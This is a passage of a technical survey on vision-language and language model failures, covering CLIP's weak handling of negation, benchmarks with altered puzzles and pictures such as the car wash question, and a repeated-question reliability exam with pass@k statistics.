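The language models in the previous section usually responded to "not", though often too weakly. Models that match pictures with captions can rank pictures almost as if it were missing. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers have built CLIP and similar models into image search, image generators and vision-language models.

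### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which each produce one vector. The score of an image $I$ and a caption $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s(I,t) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}.$$

In training, CLIP receives a large batch of images with their captions. For each image, it learns to score the right caption above all the others in the batch by minimising

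$$-\log \frac{e^{s(I,t)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(I,t_j)/\tau}},$$

where $t_j$ runs over the captions in the batch and $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences. It also learns to match each caption to the right image in the same way.

In an example with invented scores, a model compares captions with a photograph of a crowded beach. "A beach with people" scores 0.30 and "a beach with no people" scores 0.29, because the captions share nearly all their words. If the batch contains the first caption and 30,000 unrelated ones that score 0.15 each, then with $\tau = 0.01$ the right caption gets a probability of 99 percent. The model has almost nothing left to learn from this photograph, even though "no" barely changes the score. If "a beach with no people" were also in the batch, the probability would drop to 73 percent, and training would push the two captions' scores apart.

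*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) explains why that rarely happens. People seldom write captions about what a picture lacks, and a batch seldom contains both a caption and its negation. CLIP can therefore do well in training by treating a caption as an unordered bag of words. In a search for "a beach with no people", an empty beach might score only 0.26 because nothing in it matches "people", and the crowded beach would rank first.

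### NegBench

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested how well models handle negation using NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In its retrieval task, a model searches for images using captions that also state that something is absent. With these captions, three standard versions of CLIP found the target image among their top five results about 7 to 8 percentage points less often than with the original captions.

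In the other main task, a model chooses which of four descriptions fits an image. Most models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the best result on the COCO photographs was 39 percent. Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did two newer models of the same type.

The average combines very different scores for different kinds of answer. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the correct description said what was present, and 3 percent when it only said what was absent. A score that far below chance indicates a systematic error. For a picture of a cat, the correct answer might be "This image does not include a dog", and a wrong one "This image does not include a cat". A model that matches words to the picture scores the wrong answer higher because the picture contains a cat. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation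 bias.

### Whether the training objective is at fault

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to correct the bias with millions of synthetic negated captions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, argue that the contrastive objective itself causes the bias. They tested a chest X-ray model on the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]", using a measure on which 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.811 on the first and 0.429 on the second. After they retrained it on multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.851 and 0.836.

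This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show the effect of the training objective alone, because Kim and Lee also added new attention modules. The multiple-choice loss has the same basic form as CLIP's, since both reward the right candidate relative to the others. The main change is that the loss now directly compares true and false statements about the same disease, as with the two beach captions in one batch.

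Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim, that no training could produce an ideal CLIP. They prove that when cosine similarity measures meaning, no arrangement of vectors can both represent basic image content and meet their conditions for negation. One condition is that a caption $x$ is less similar to its negation $\neg x$ than any other caption is. Another is that two negated captions are more similar to each other than the original captions are, because they have more meaning in common. The obvious way to meet the first condition is to put the negation directly opposite the original, so that $g(\neg x) = -g(x)$. But then

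$$g(\neg x)\cdot g(\neg y) = g(x)\cdot g(y),$$

which violates the second.

These conditions are stricter than most applications need. Another is that a picture of people must match "no people" less well than any other caption, even "a red bus". A search engine looking for a beach with no people only needs to rank empty beaches above crowded ones, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

### A negation direction in the text encoder

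Sammani and colleagues looked for negation inside CLIP's text encoder. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions in varied ways, then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the negated versions. In all three CLIP models, the probe was at least 99 percent accurate at the fourth layer, so the encoder still carries information about negation at that point. But the probe only has to detect that a caption contains a negation, which is much easier than representing what the caption excludes.

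To test whether the information is useful, they steered the encoder. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activation $h$ at every layer with

$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w, \qquad \alpha = 0.13.$$

They tested this on 25,000 photographs and 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". They used a vision-language model to judge whether each result showed the right scene and, if so, whether it left out what the query excluded. The table shows how often the first result passed both checks, using judge models of three sizes.

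| Method | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.9% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| CLIP retrained on 12 million examples | 53.1% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.0% |

Two of the three judges put the retrained model slightly ahead of steering on the first result, although the paper states that steering beat every alternative. Steering clearly led on how often at least one of the top five results was correct, with 98 percent against 88 according to the largest judge. It also needed only 4,000 captions and no images. On a separate test of ten queries for unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper, steering ranked a correct image first for eight queries, the original CLIP for six and the retrained model for five. With so few queries, that difference could easily be chance.

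These gains suggest a partial readout failure. But the added vector is the same for every query, so it can't specify what to exclude, and it might help partly by favouring sparse pictures, which are less likely to contain any given object.

The study also argues that the usual retrieval scores are misleading. They count only one labelled image as correct, although many photographs may fit "a kitchen with no person in sight". They also don't separate finding the right scene from respecting the negation. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on captions with altered wording. On NegBench queries, its first result showed the right scene 60.9 percent of the time, and showed the right scene without the excluded thing 51.7 percent of the time. The original CLIP's figures were 46.7 and 39.4 percent. When the scene was right, NegCLIP left out the excluded thing 85 percent of the time and CLIP 84 percent,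 so nearly all of NegCLIP's advantage came from finding the right scene more often.

### Rewording the query

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, handle negated captions by giving CLIP only affirmative phrases. For "a beach with no people", their method matches "a beach" and then lowers the score of images that match "people". For a caption that only says "no people", it takes the image's score $e$ for "people" and reflects it around a reference value $c$, which gives $2c - e$, so strong evidence of people produces a low score.

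The table compares the approaches on NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs. Kang and colleagues propose replacing cosine similarity with token-by-patch scoring, which compares each word with each part of the image.

| Method | Correct answer only negates | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 6.8% | 39.3% |
| Retraining on negated captions | 33.2% | 54.2% |
| Token-by-patch scoring | 6.6% | 48.6% |
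| Rewording, each caption scored alone | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| Rewording, captions scored together | 84.5% | 78.7% |

Some of these figures come from separate publications, so small differences between them mean little. But the new geometry didn't help at all with purely negative answers, while rewording helped a great deal without any change to the original encoders. CLIP can evidently recognise whether people are in a picture, but it fails to combine that with "no" when it scores the whole caption.

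In image search, simply deleting the excluded part of the query raised CLIP's share of correct first results from 25.0 to 29.4 percent, and the full method raised it to 33.3 percent. The method also raised the multiple-choice accuracy of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, from 25.1 to 84.8 percent. Its main limit is that it relies on whether objects are present, which isn't enough to judge a description such as "a skier not looking at the camera".

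### Leaving something out of an image or video

Image generators have a similar problem. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The object still had to appear, so a model couldn't pass by leaving it out. Nine models did worse on the negated prompts. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0 to 31.3 percent. A model that ignored "non-red" entirely would rarely draw a red cup, so a score this low suggests that the word "red" influences the picture.

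CLIP's training can't fully explain why image generators fail at negation. Qwen-Image reads prompts with a vision-language model instead of CLIP, and its accuracy on single statements still fell from 67.5 to 35.2 percent when the statements were negated. Replacing the text encoder of an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a version of CLIP trained on negation raised the generator's overall accuracy only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The two versions of the generator ran with slightly different settings, but the result suggests that a generator also has to learn to use what the encoder represents.

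Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested both open and commercial models in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. Their automatic measure subtracts how strongly the excluded thing appears with a negated prompt from how strongly it appears with a positive one, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the negation had no effect. Three open models scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. The measure is probably too harsh, since human raters found more complete successes, but they still saw the excluded thing in 87.3 percent of images from two of the open models. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have successors, which the study didn't test.

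There is less evidence on image editing. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites NeIn, a 2025 benchmark on which editing models struggled to remove or exclude what an instruction named. NeIn predates the current editing models.

In *NEGATE*, Kang and Lin (2026) tested three open video models on prompts such as "a person holding a phone but not using it". An AI judge rated 36 percent of Mochi's videos as violating the negation, compared with 38 percent for CogVideoX and 44 percent for HunyuanVideo. A common remedy is a negative prompt, a separate field that lists unwanted content and steers the model away from it throughout generation. Using one with Mochi raised the violation rate from 36 to 42 percent.

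Kang and Lin's own method steers more selectively. At each step, a video model computes an update $\delta$ that moves the video towards the prompt. The method also computes the direction $a$ that would move it towards the excluded content, and replaces the update with

$$\delta^* = \delta - \frac{\max(0,\ a^\top\delta - b)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

The method changes an update only if the update moves further towards the excluded content than a limit $b$ allows. The limit is loose at first, while the scene takes shape, and tightens later. This cut Mochi's violations to 23 percent without retraining. The judge used the same automatic reading of the negation as the method, so it would miss errors in that reading. However, 50 human viewers also strongly preferred the results. Kang and Lin measured the gain only on Mochi and did not test any leading commercial video model.

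### Questions about what is absent

Vision-language models do better, but negation still causes errors. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them on negated questions and found that accuracy first fell and then rose with model size. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested newer open models on the same benchmark, where each question has two possible answers. Three models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 65 and 73 percent.

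Cai and colleagues also tried giving models a fixed rule to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other answer. The rule helped the InternVL3 models but lowered Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy from 51.0 to 29.8 percent, probably because that model often answered the positive question and never switched to the other answer. A better method had each model write a one-sentence strategy for each type of question, using a few examples. This improved all the models, by 14 points for InternVL3 8B but only 3 for Qwen3-VL 2B. The most capable commercial model in the study was GPT-4o, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 perform.

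Rewording a question to remove a negation works better when someone other than the model does it. Elfatairy and colleagues had eight vision-language models check generated images by answering either a positive question ("is the bench wooden?") or a negated one ("is the bench non-wooden?"). All eight, including models with 32 and 38 billion parameters, agreed less with human judgments when the question was negated.

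### Telling a robot what not to do

A robot that ignores "except the knife" in an instruction may hand someone the knife. Li and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. In simulation, the model π0.5 succeeded on 92.8 percent of ordinary instructions but only 2.6 percent of negated ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". π0 succeeded on 15.4 percent of the negated instructions, and GR00T on 1.1 percent.

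The researchers compared three remedies on π0.5:

| Remedy | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| Another model rewords the instruction | 71.6% | 55.7% |
| Retraining with demonstrations of negated instructions | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Small added layers, no new demonstrations | 92.5% | 88.5% |

Rewording turns the example into an instruction such as "place the hamburger on the plate". Rewording probably did worse here than it could have, because the model that did it had only 2 billion parameters and also introduced errors into ordinary instructions.

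Li and colleagues designed their method, the added layers, after tracing how instructions affect movement. When they stopped the part of the model that generates actions from attending to the text in the deeper layers, the planned movements still differed between allowed and excluded objects. When they stopped the image vectors from attending to the text, the difference almost disappeared. The instruction therefore acts mainly by changing how the model represents the image.

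The new layers adjust the representation of a negated instruction. Their training also aligns the image vectors with the vectors for an allowed instruction, such as the one about the hamburger. Without that alignment, the success rate on negated instructions was only 21.4 percent, which suggests a readout failure.

The method also worked on a physical robot arm, where success on negated instructions rose from 12.4 to 88.8 percent across five household tasks. The researchers adapted the model to a given set of negated instructions, each paired with the actions it allows, so it may have learned what those instructions mean rather than how "except" works in general. Testing it on exclusions that never appeared in training would show whether it learned the general rule.

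## Familiar puzzles and pictures with one detail changed

A model that answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" with "Madrid" is answering a more familiar question. The same kind of error can occur without negation when a puzzle or picture closely resembles a well-known one. The model may give the well-known answer even though a changed detail makes it wrong.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues gave leading models of 2024 and 2025 two sets of easy problems. A program generated one set and could make the problems longer without changing the kind of reasoning they required. The tasks included counting words or letters in a paragraph, evaluating logical formulas and planning a trip on a budget. When formulas were nested up to four levels deep, OpenAI's o1 nearly always identified which of four combinations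 of true and false values made the formula true. With up to twelve levels, it was right 35 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When a trip had to include 8 of 20 cities, o1 solved 75 percent of the problems in at least one of five attempts, DeepSeek-R1 solved 5 percent and GPT-4o solved none. The researchers attribute such failures partly to small errors that accumulate over many steps, as in long counts.

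Length can't explain the failures on the other set. The researchers took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, four people and their supplies, weighing 290 kilograms in total, have to cross a river in a boat that carries 100. In the altered version the boat carries 300, so one crossing is enough. The researchers also reworded 64 of the altered puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The table shows accuracy.

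| Model | Original (97) | Altered (97) | Altered (64) | Altered and reworded (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did worse on the altered puzzles in the full set, although they are much easier. But the gap is partly due to how the puzzles were selected. The people who wrote the altered puzzles had to check that large models still gave the old answer, and try again if they didn't. For the reworded versions, the researchers did the opposite and looked for rewrites that the model that wrote them could also solve. On the set of 64, o3 scored 75 percent on the altered puzzles and 73 percent on the originals.

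The solutions are better evidence that the models were recalling the original puzzles. Human reviewers found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

### The chameleon puzzle

One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

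A meeting between a purple and a yellow chameleon changes the numbers from $(p, y, m)$ to

$$(p-1,\ y-1,\ m+2).$$

Adding 2 and subtracting 1 have the same effect on the remainder after division by 3. Each meeting therefore shifts all three remainders equally, so colours that start with different remainders always keep different remainders. The starting numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. The chameleons can never all become one colour, because the other two colours would then both number zero and have equal remainders.

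The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after those 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon, so the answer is yes and can be found without using remainders.

Gemini 1.5 Pro used remainders anyway and answered no. It wrote that a final state with only maroon chameleons would leave a remainder of 1. In fact, 47 leaves a remainder of 2, which is consistent with the start. o1 answered yes after showing that remainders don't rule out an all-maroon island, but it didn't describe the meetings that would produce one. The researchers scored this answer as correct, although the argument is incomplete.

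*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) finds the same tendency in nine models. They answered 84.9 percent of genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of questions that sound like riddles and have no trick. They treated about half of these plain questions as if they needed an inventive answer. Models that could reproduce more of the genuine riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them, which suggests that memory accounts for part of the high score.

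### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

The best-known image test is VLMBias, from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which uses pictures of familiar subjects with one feature changed. An image generator added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and people discarded the unclear results. Other pictures show an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, a flag with a star missing, or a chessboard with an extra row. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

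Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows average accuracy on the test pictures for these models and for GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

| Subject | Five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2% | 5% |
| Logos | 6% | 15% |
| Flags | 9% | 26% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 85% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 18% |
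| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22% | 18% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 48% |
| Average | 17% | 31% |

The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions and half of the pictures show the original illusion. Without them, the five models average 11 percent and GPT-5 averages 28 percent. Much of GPT-5's advantage comes from chess pieces, and it still got nearly all the animals wrong. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

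About 76 percent of the five models' answers were the usual ones, such as four legs for a dog. Models also miscount neutral shapes, but those errors don't all fall on one number suggested by the subject. The patterned grids show that the expected number needn't come from training, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns. When models miscounted the marks in the odd cell, more than half of their wrong answers still matched the surrounding cells.

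Larger open models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones in the same family. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, answered correctly for 74 percent of the animals.

In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 vision-language models averaged 91.6 percent on normal pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones, while people scored near the maximum on both. CounterCount and VLMBias use different pictures, so the higher score on CounterCount doesn't by itself show that models have improved.

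### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a social media user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The software company Opper then put the question to 53 models, and 42 of them said "walk" on the first attempt (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). A forum post by the company's founder, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, adds that GPT-5 was right in seven of ten attempts and that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent said "drive". Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but the question evidently misleads people too.

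Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance affects the answer in seven open models. They computed

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

for distances $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. In every model, the two curves had nearly the same shape:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

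with $\delta$ between −2.0 and −10.1. If the models treated the car's presence as a requirement, the car wash curve would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, six models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

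The shift suggests that the requirement influences the answer but that the short distance outweighs it. However, part of the shift could come from a simple association between "car" and "drive".

A model that favors the cautious option can also answer "drive" without considering the requirement. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes a hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in essentially every case where the requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18 percent of cases where it didn't. The figures were 92 and 31 percent for GPT-5.4, and 96 and 10 percent for people. The hardest questions were still those like the original, in which something had to be at the destination, and GPT-5.4 answered only 47 percent of them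 correctly.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to give a plan for 54.8 percent of them, and GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5 percent. The researchers kept requests that had already misled a strong model, so these figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. All of these results predate the models released in autumn 2026.

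### When the familiar context is gone

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 76 to 35 percent. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The familiar context therefore causes many of the errors. Removing the background wouldn't have helped if the models had no representation of the fifth leg. But without the backgrounds, accuracy rose by only about half as much as the usual answers fell, so other wrong answers became more common. Many models evidently had trouble counting the parts even when they no longer relied on the usual number.

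The researchers also trained linear probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The probes were right 95 percent of the time on the image encoder's output and 89 percent on the language model's last layer. The model itself was right 50 percent of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

This looks like a readout failure, but the probe evidence has two limitations. The five-legged animals were made by adding a leg to an existing picture, so a probe could partly be detecting traces of the editing. The last-layer probe also read an average over many positions, so its result doesn't show that the information reached the position where the model answers. *CounterCount* gives some support for a readout failure, because directing the models' attention to the parts they had to count moved their answers towards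 what the picture showed.

Training can weaken the expectation, but perhaps only for one subject. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models scored zero on the altered animals at first, and 22 to 35 percent after training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals. Their gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

### Whether the model is correcting a typing error

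A more charitable explanation, similar to the one for "What is not the capital of Spain?", is that the model may treat the change as a mistake and answer the famous puzzle instead. Suppose that 1,000 people try to send the original chameleon puzzle for every person who sends the altered one on purpose, and that one in 200 of those 1,000 accidentally types 15 instead of 13. Then five of every six people who send the altered text want the answer to the original.

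This reading fits the chameleon puzzle, where one digit changed, but it fits other puzzles less well. One altered puzzle states that all twelve coins are counterfeit and asks how to find the counterfeit ones, a change someone is unlikely to make by accident. No likely typo would turn a question whose right answer is "walk" into the car wash question either.

The models' answers are also evidence against the idea that they were correcting a slip. Someone correcting a slip would restore the original number or mention the assumption, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 worked with the altered figure of 15 purple chameleons. In the river puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that the load was 290 kilograms, noted that this was within the limit of 300, and still concluded that the group needed five crossings. When a puzzle about ducks included a chicken, o1 kept the original answer by explaining that "Chicken"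 was one duck's nickname.

A model may answer the original puzzle only because it treats the odd detail as the user's mistake. If so, an explicit warning that the detail is deliberate should prevent the error. This is a better test than rewording the puzzle. Better scores on reworded puzzles can't settle the question, since a reworded puzzle has no famous original to restore.

Vo and colleagues told models to answer only from the picture, not from prior knowledge, and average accuracy rose by less than two points. Asking the models to double-check their answers added less than three. A stronger version gave two models a labelled picture of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal, and stated that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10 to 61 percent. This is weak support for the charitable reading, because a model that always answered "five" would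 score 75 percent on these pictures.

With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual answer 13 percent of the time, down from 97 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8 percent. It still miscounted when it stopped giving the usual number, so a guess about the user's intention can't fully explain its errors. The models in *CounterCount* responded better to warnings, and they also relied more on the picture when they reasoned before answering.

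Wu and colleagues found that warnings helped considerably with impossible requests in both models they tested. They also looked at cases in which a model had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, as GPT-5.5 did on 22 percent of the requests. When they asked four models the underlying question without the original task, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The model had already recognised the problem in all these cases, which makes the high accuracy less surprising.

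A warning can also make a model too cautious. Li and colleagues tested four models with three general instructions, one of which was to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the twelve pairings of model and instruction clearly improved the model's ability to tell when a requirement applied. Another prompt, asking the model to imagine that the key object or place was unavailable, increased by 31 percentage points how often DeepSeek-R1 applied a requirement that wasn't present. Tests with altered puzzles and pictures likewise need the originals as a control, since a model that always expects a trick would do well on the altered versions and badly on the originals.

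Asking a model to restate the question would show whether it registers the changed detail before it answers. The closest test is in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), which asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no other instructions, the model never said "drive". When it had to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it said "drive" 85 percent of the time. When it was given facts about the user's car, including where it was parked, it said "drive" only 30 percent of the time. The model could therefore work out that the car had to be at the car wash, but usually didn't do so before it recommended walking.

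*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the only instruction was to describe the situation and task, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials, each time with the explanation that the car had to be there. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt from a real product, the model answered "drive" in at most 30 percent of trials.

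## Asking the same simple question many times

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question correctly in some trials and wrongly in others, even with identical instructions. Asking each question only once can't reveal this inconsistency. In Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, models answer each question several times, along with close variants of it.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. Of these families, 79 use pictures and 57 use only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

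The answer to the question about coffee mugs without steam, from the first section, is four, because only the mugs in the foreground count. For another question, models look at a picture of a neon sign and list what colour every word's third letter is, from the first word to the last. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. Kelly and colleagues report that models from more than one company failed this question too.

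### Choosing the questions

The researchers started from AI errors that people had shared widely on social media. They gathered 500 pilot prompts and sorted them into 23 skills, such as simple arithmetic and following strict instructions. In May and June 2026 they wrote new seed questions for these skills. Each seed had to test a single skill, and reviewers had to agree that it was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail it.

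The researchers also ran each seed four times on five models (GPT-5.5, the Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 versions of Claude, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1) and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. In all, 321 seeds met the conditions. The final exam covers 20 of the 23 skills, with abstract analogies among the three left out. It covers some skills only thinly, such as cause and effect, which has two families.

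This filter probably makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions, but the filter is fairly loose. Even if all five models answered a question correctly 97 percent of the time, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one error in 20 attempts.

It is hard to design a question that tests only one skill. To count the mugs that aren't steaming, a model has to separate foreground from background, notice the steam, apply "not" and count. A wrong answer of "three" doesn't show which step failed.

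### Four prompts, sixteen answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent. Its chances of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts, and of succeeding every time, are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and four attempts, these are 99.8 and 41 percent.

In practice, researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of answers. Each model in the exam answered each prompt six times, without web search or code, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the usual estimates for four attempts are

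$$\text{pass@}4 = 1-\frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

These are the chances that four answers drawn at random from the six include at least one correct answer, or only correct ones.

| Correct answers out of six | Single-attempt accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
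| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family version of pass^4 is stricter because it requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts, or 16 in total, as Faisal explains. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also refers to 16 correct answers in a row. The scores seem to include partial credit, since GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent doesn't match a whole number of the 136 families (125 would be 91.9 percent and 126 would be 92.6). The estimates in the table would produce such fractions.

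Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, and all five scored 100 percent on the family version of pass@4, which requires only one success. When every attempt had to succeed, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 80.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

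With only 136 families, chance noticeably affects these scores. To estimate this effect, the researchers drew a random sample of families with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time. A simpler calculation gives Astra a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so its lead over Carbon is probably real, but smaller gaps may be due to chance.

The screening may also have helped OpenAI's models. Four of the five models the researchers used for it came from Google and Anthropic, so the exam may contain more questions of the kind those companies' models miss.

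### Seventy-two wrong answers

If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of answering each prompt correctly, its chance of giving 16 correct answers would be

$$0.97^{16} \approx 61.4\%.$$

The top five models did much better than that, so their errors cluster in particular families. This conclusion depends on how many correct answers a family requires. If it required only four, independent errors would give $0.97^4 \approx 88.5$ percent, and the observed 85.8 percent would show no sign of clustering.

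Astra's errors were clustered in a few families. It answered 97.8 percent of single attempts correctly, so about 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong. If those errors were independent, they would affect about 56 families, and Astra's family score would be about 70 percent instead of 92.4. Under the usual estimates, a single wrong answer removes two thirds of a family's credit. Astra lost credit equivalent to about ten families, so all of its errors must be in roughly 11 to 15 of the 136.

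Some questions are harder for a model than others, which is enough to produce clustering. A model that is always right on 90 percent of the families and 70 percent accurate on the rest would have an overall accuracy of 97 percent. It would give 16 correct answers for about 90 percent of the families.

A model passes a family only by giving 16 correct answers, so the share of families it fails is higher than its error rate on single questions. Astra fails about one family in thirteen, but someone who asks it one of these questions once would get a wrong answer about one time in 45. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) presents the family figure as a share of questions, writing that roughly one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries.

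Clustering also affects what the exam implies for longer tasks. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates compound. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, a model with 97 percent accuracy will fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. If errors are clustered, the number of steps matters less than whether the task includes a kind of step that the model is bad at. Astra could repeat most of the exam's easy operations many times without an error, but might fail quickly on a task that requires an operation it is bad at.

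### Why reasoning helps less with pictures

Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. Pictures appear in 58 percent of the prompts. Even if every other kind of error came from text-only prompts, a wrong answer would be about twice as likely on a prompt with a picture as on one without. If the figures pool all 18 models, the weaker ones contributed most of the errors, and the strongest models may make a different mix of errors.

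Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved performance far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. Techkoll likewise reports that more computing time doesn't solve the problem.

The neon sign suggests a reason. Written reasoning helps a model spell out a word it has read on the sign and find the third letter, but the letter's colour has to come from the image encoder. If the encoder has blurred the colours of neighbouring letters, more text won't restore them. This fits the earlier results on coloured cubes, where reasoning hardly improved the counts, and on clocks, where one reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart.

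Cutting a picture into pieces and processing each one separately might help more, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4 counted line crossings. The models in the exam couldn't run code to do this, so their scores measure what a model can do by itself. A product that lets the model enlarge parts of a picture might make fewer of these errors.

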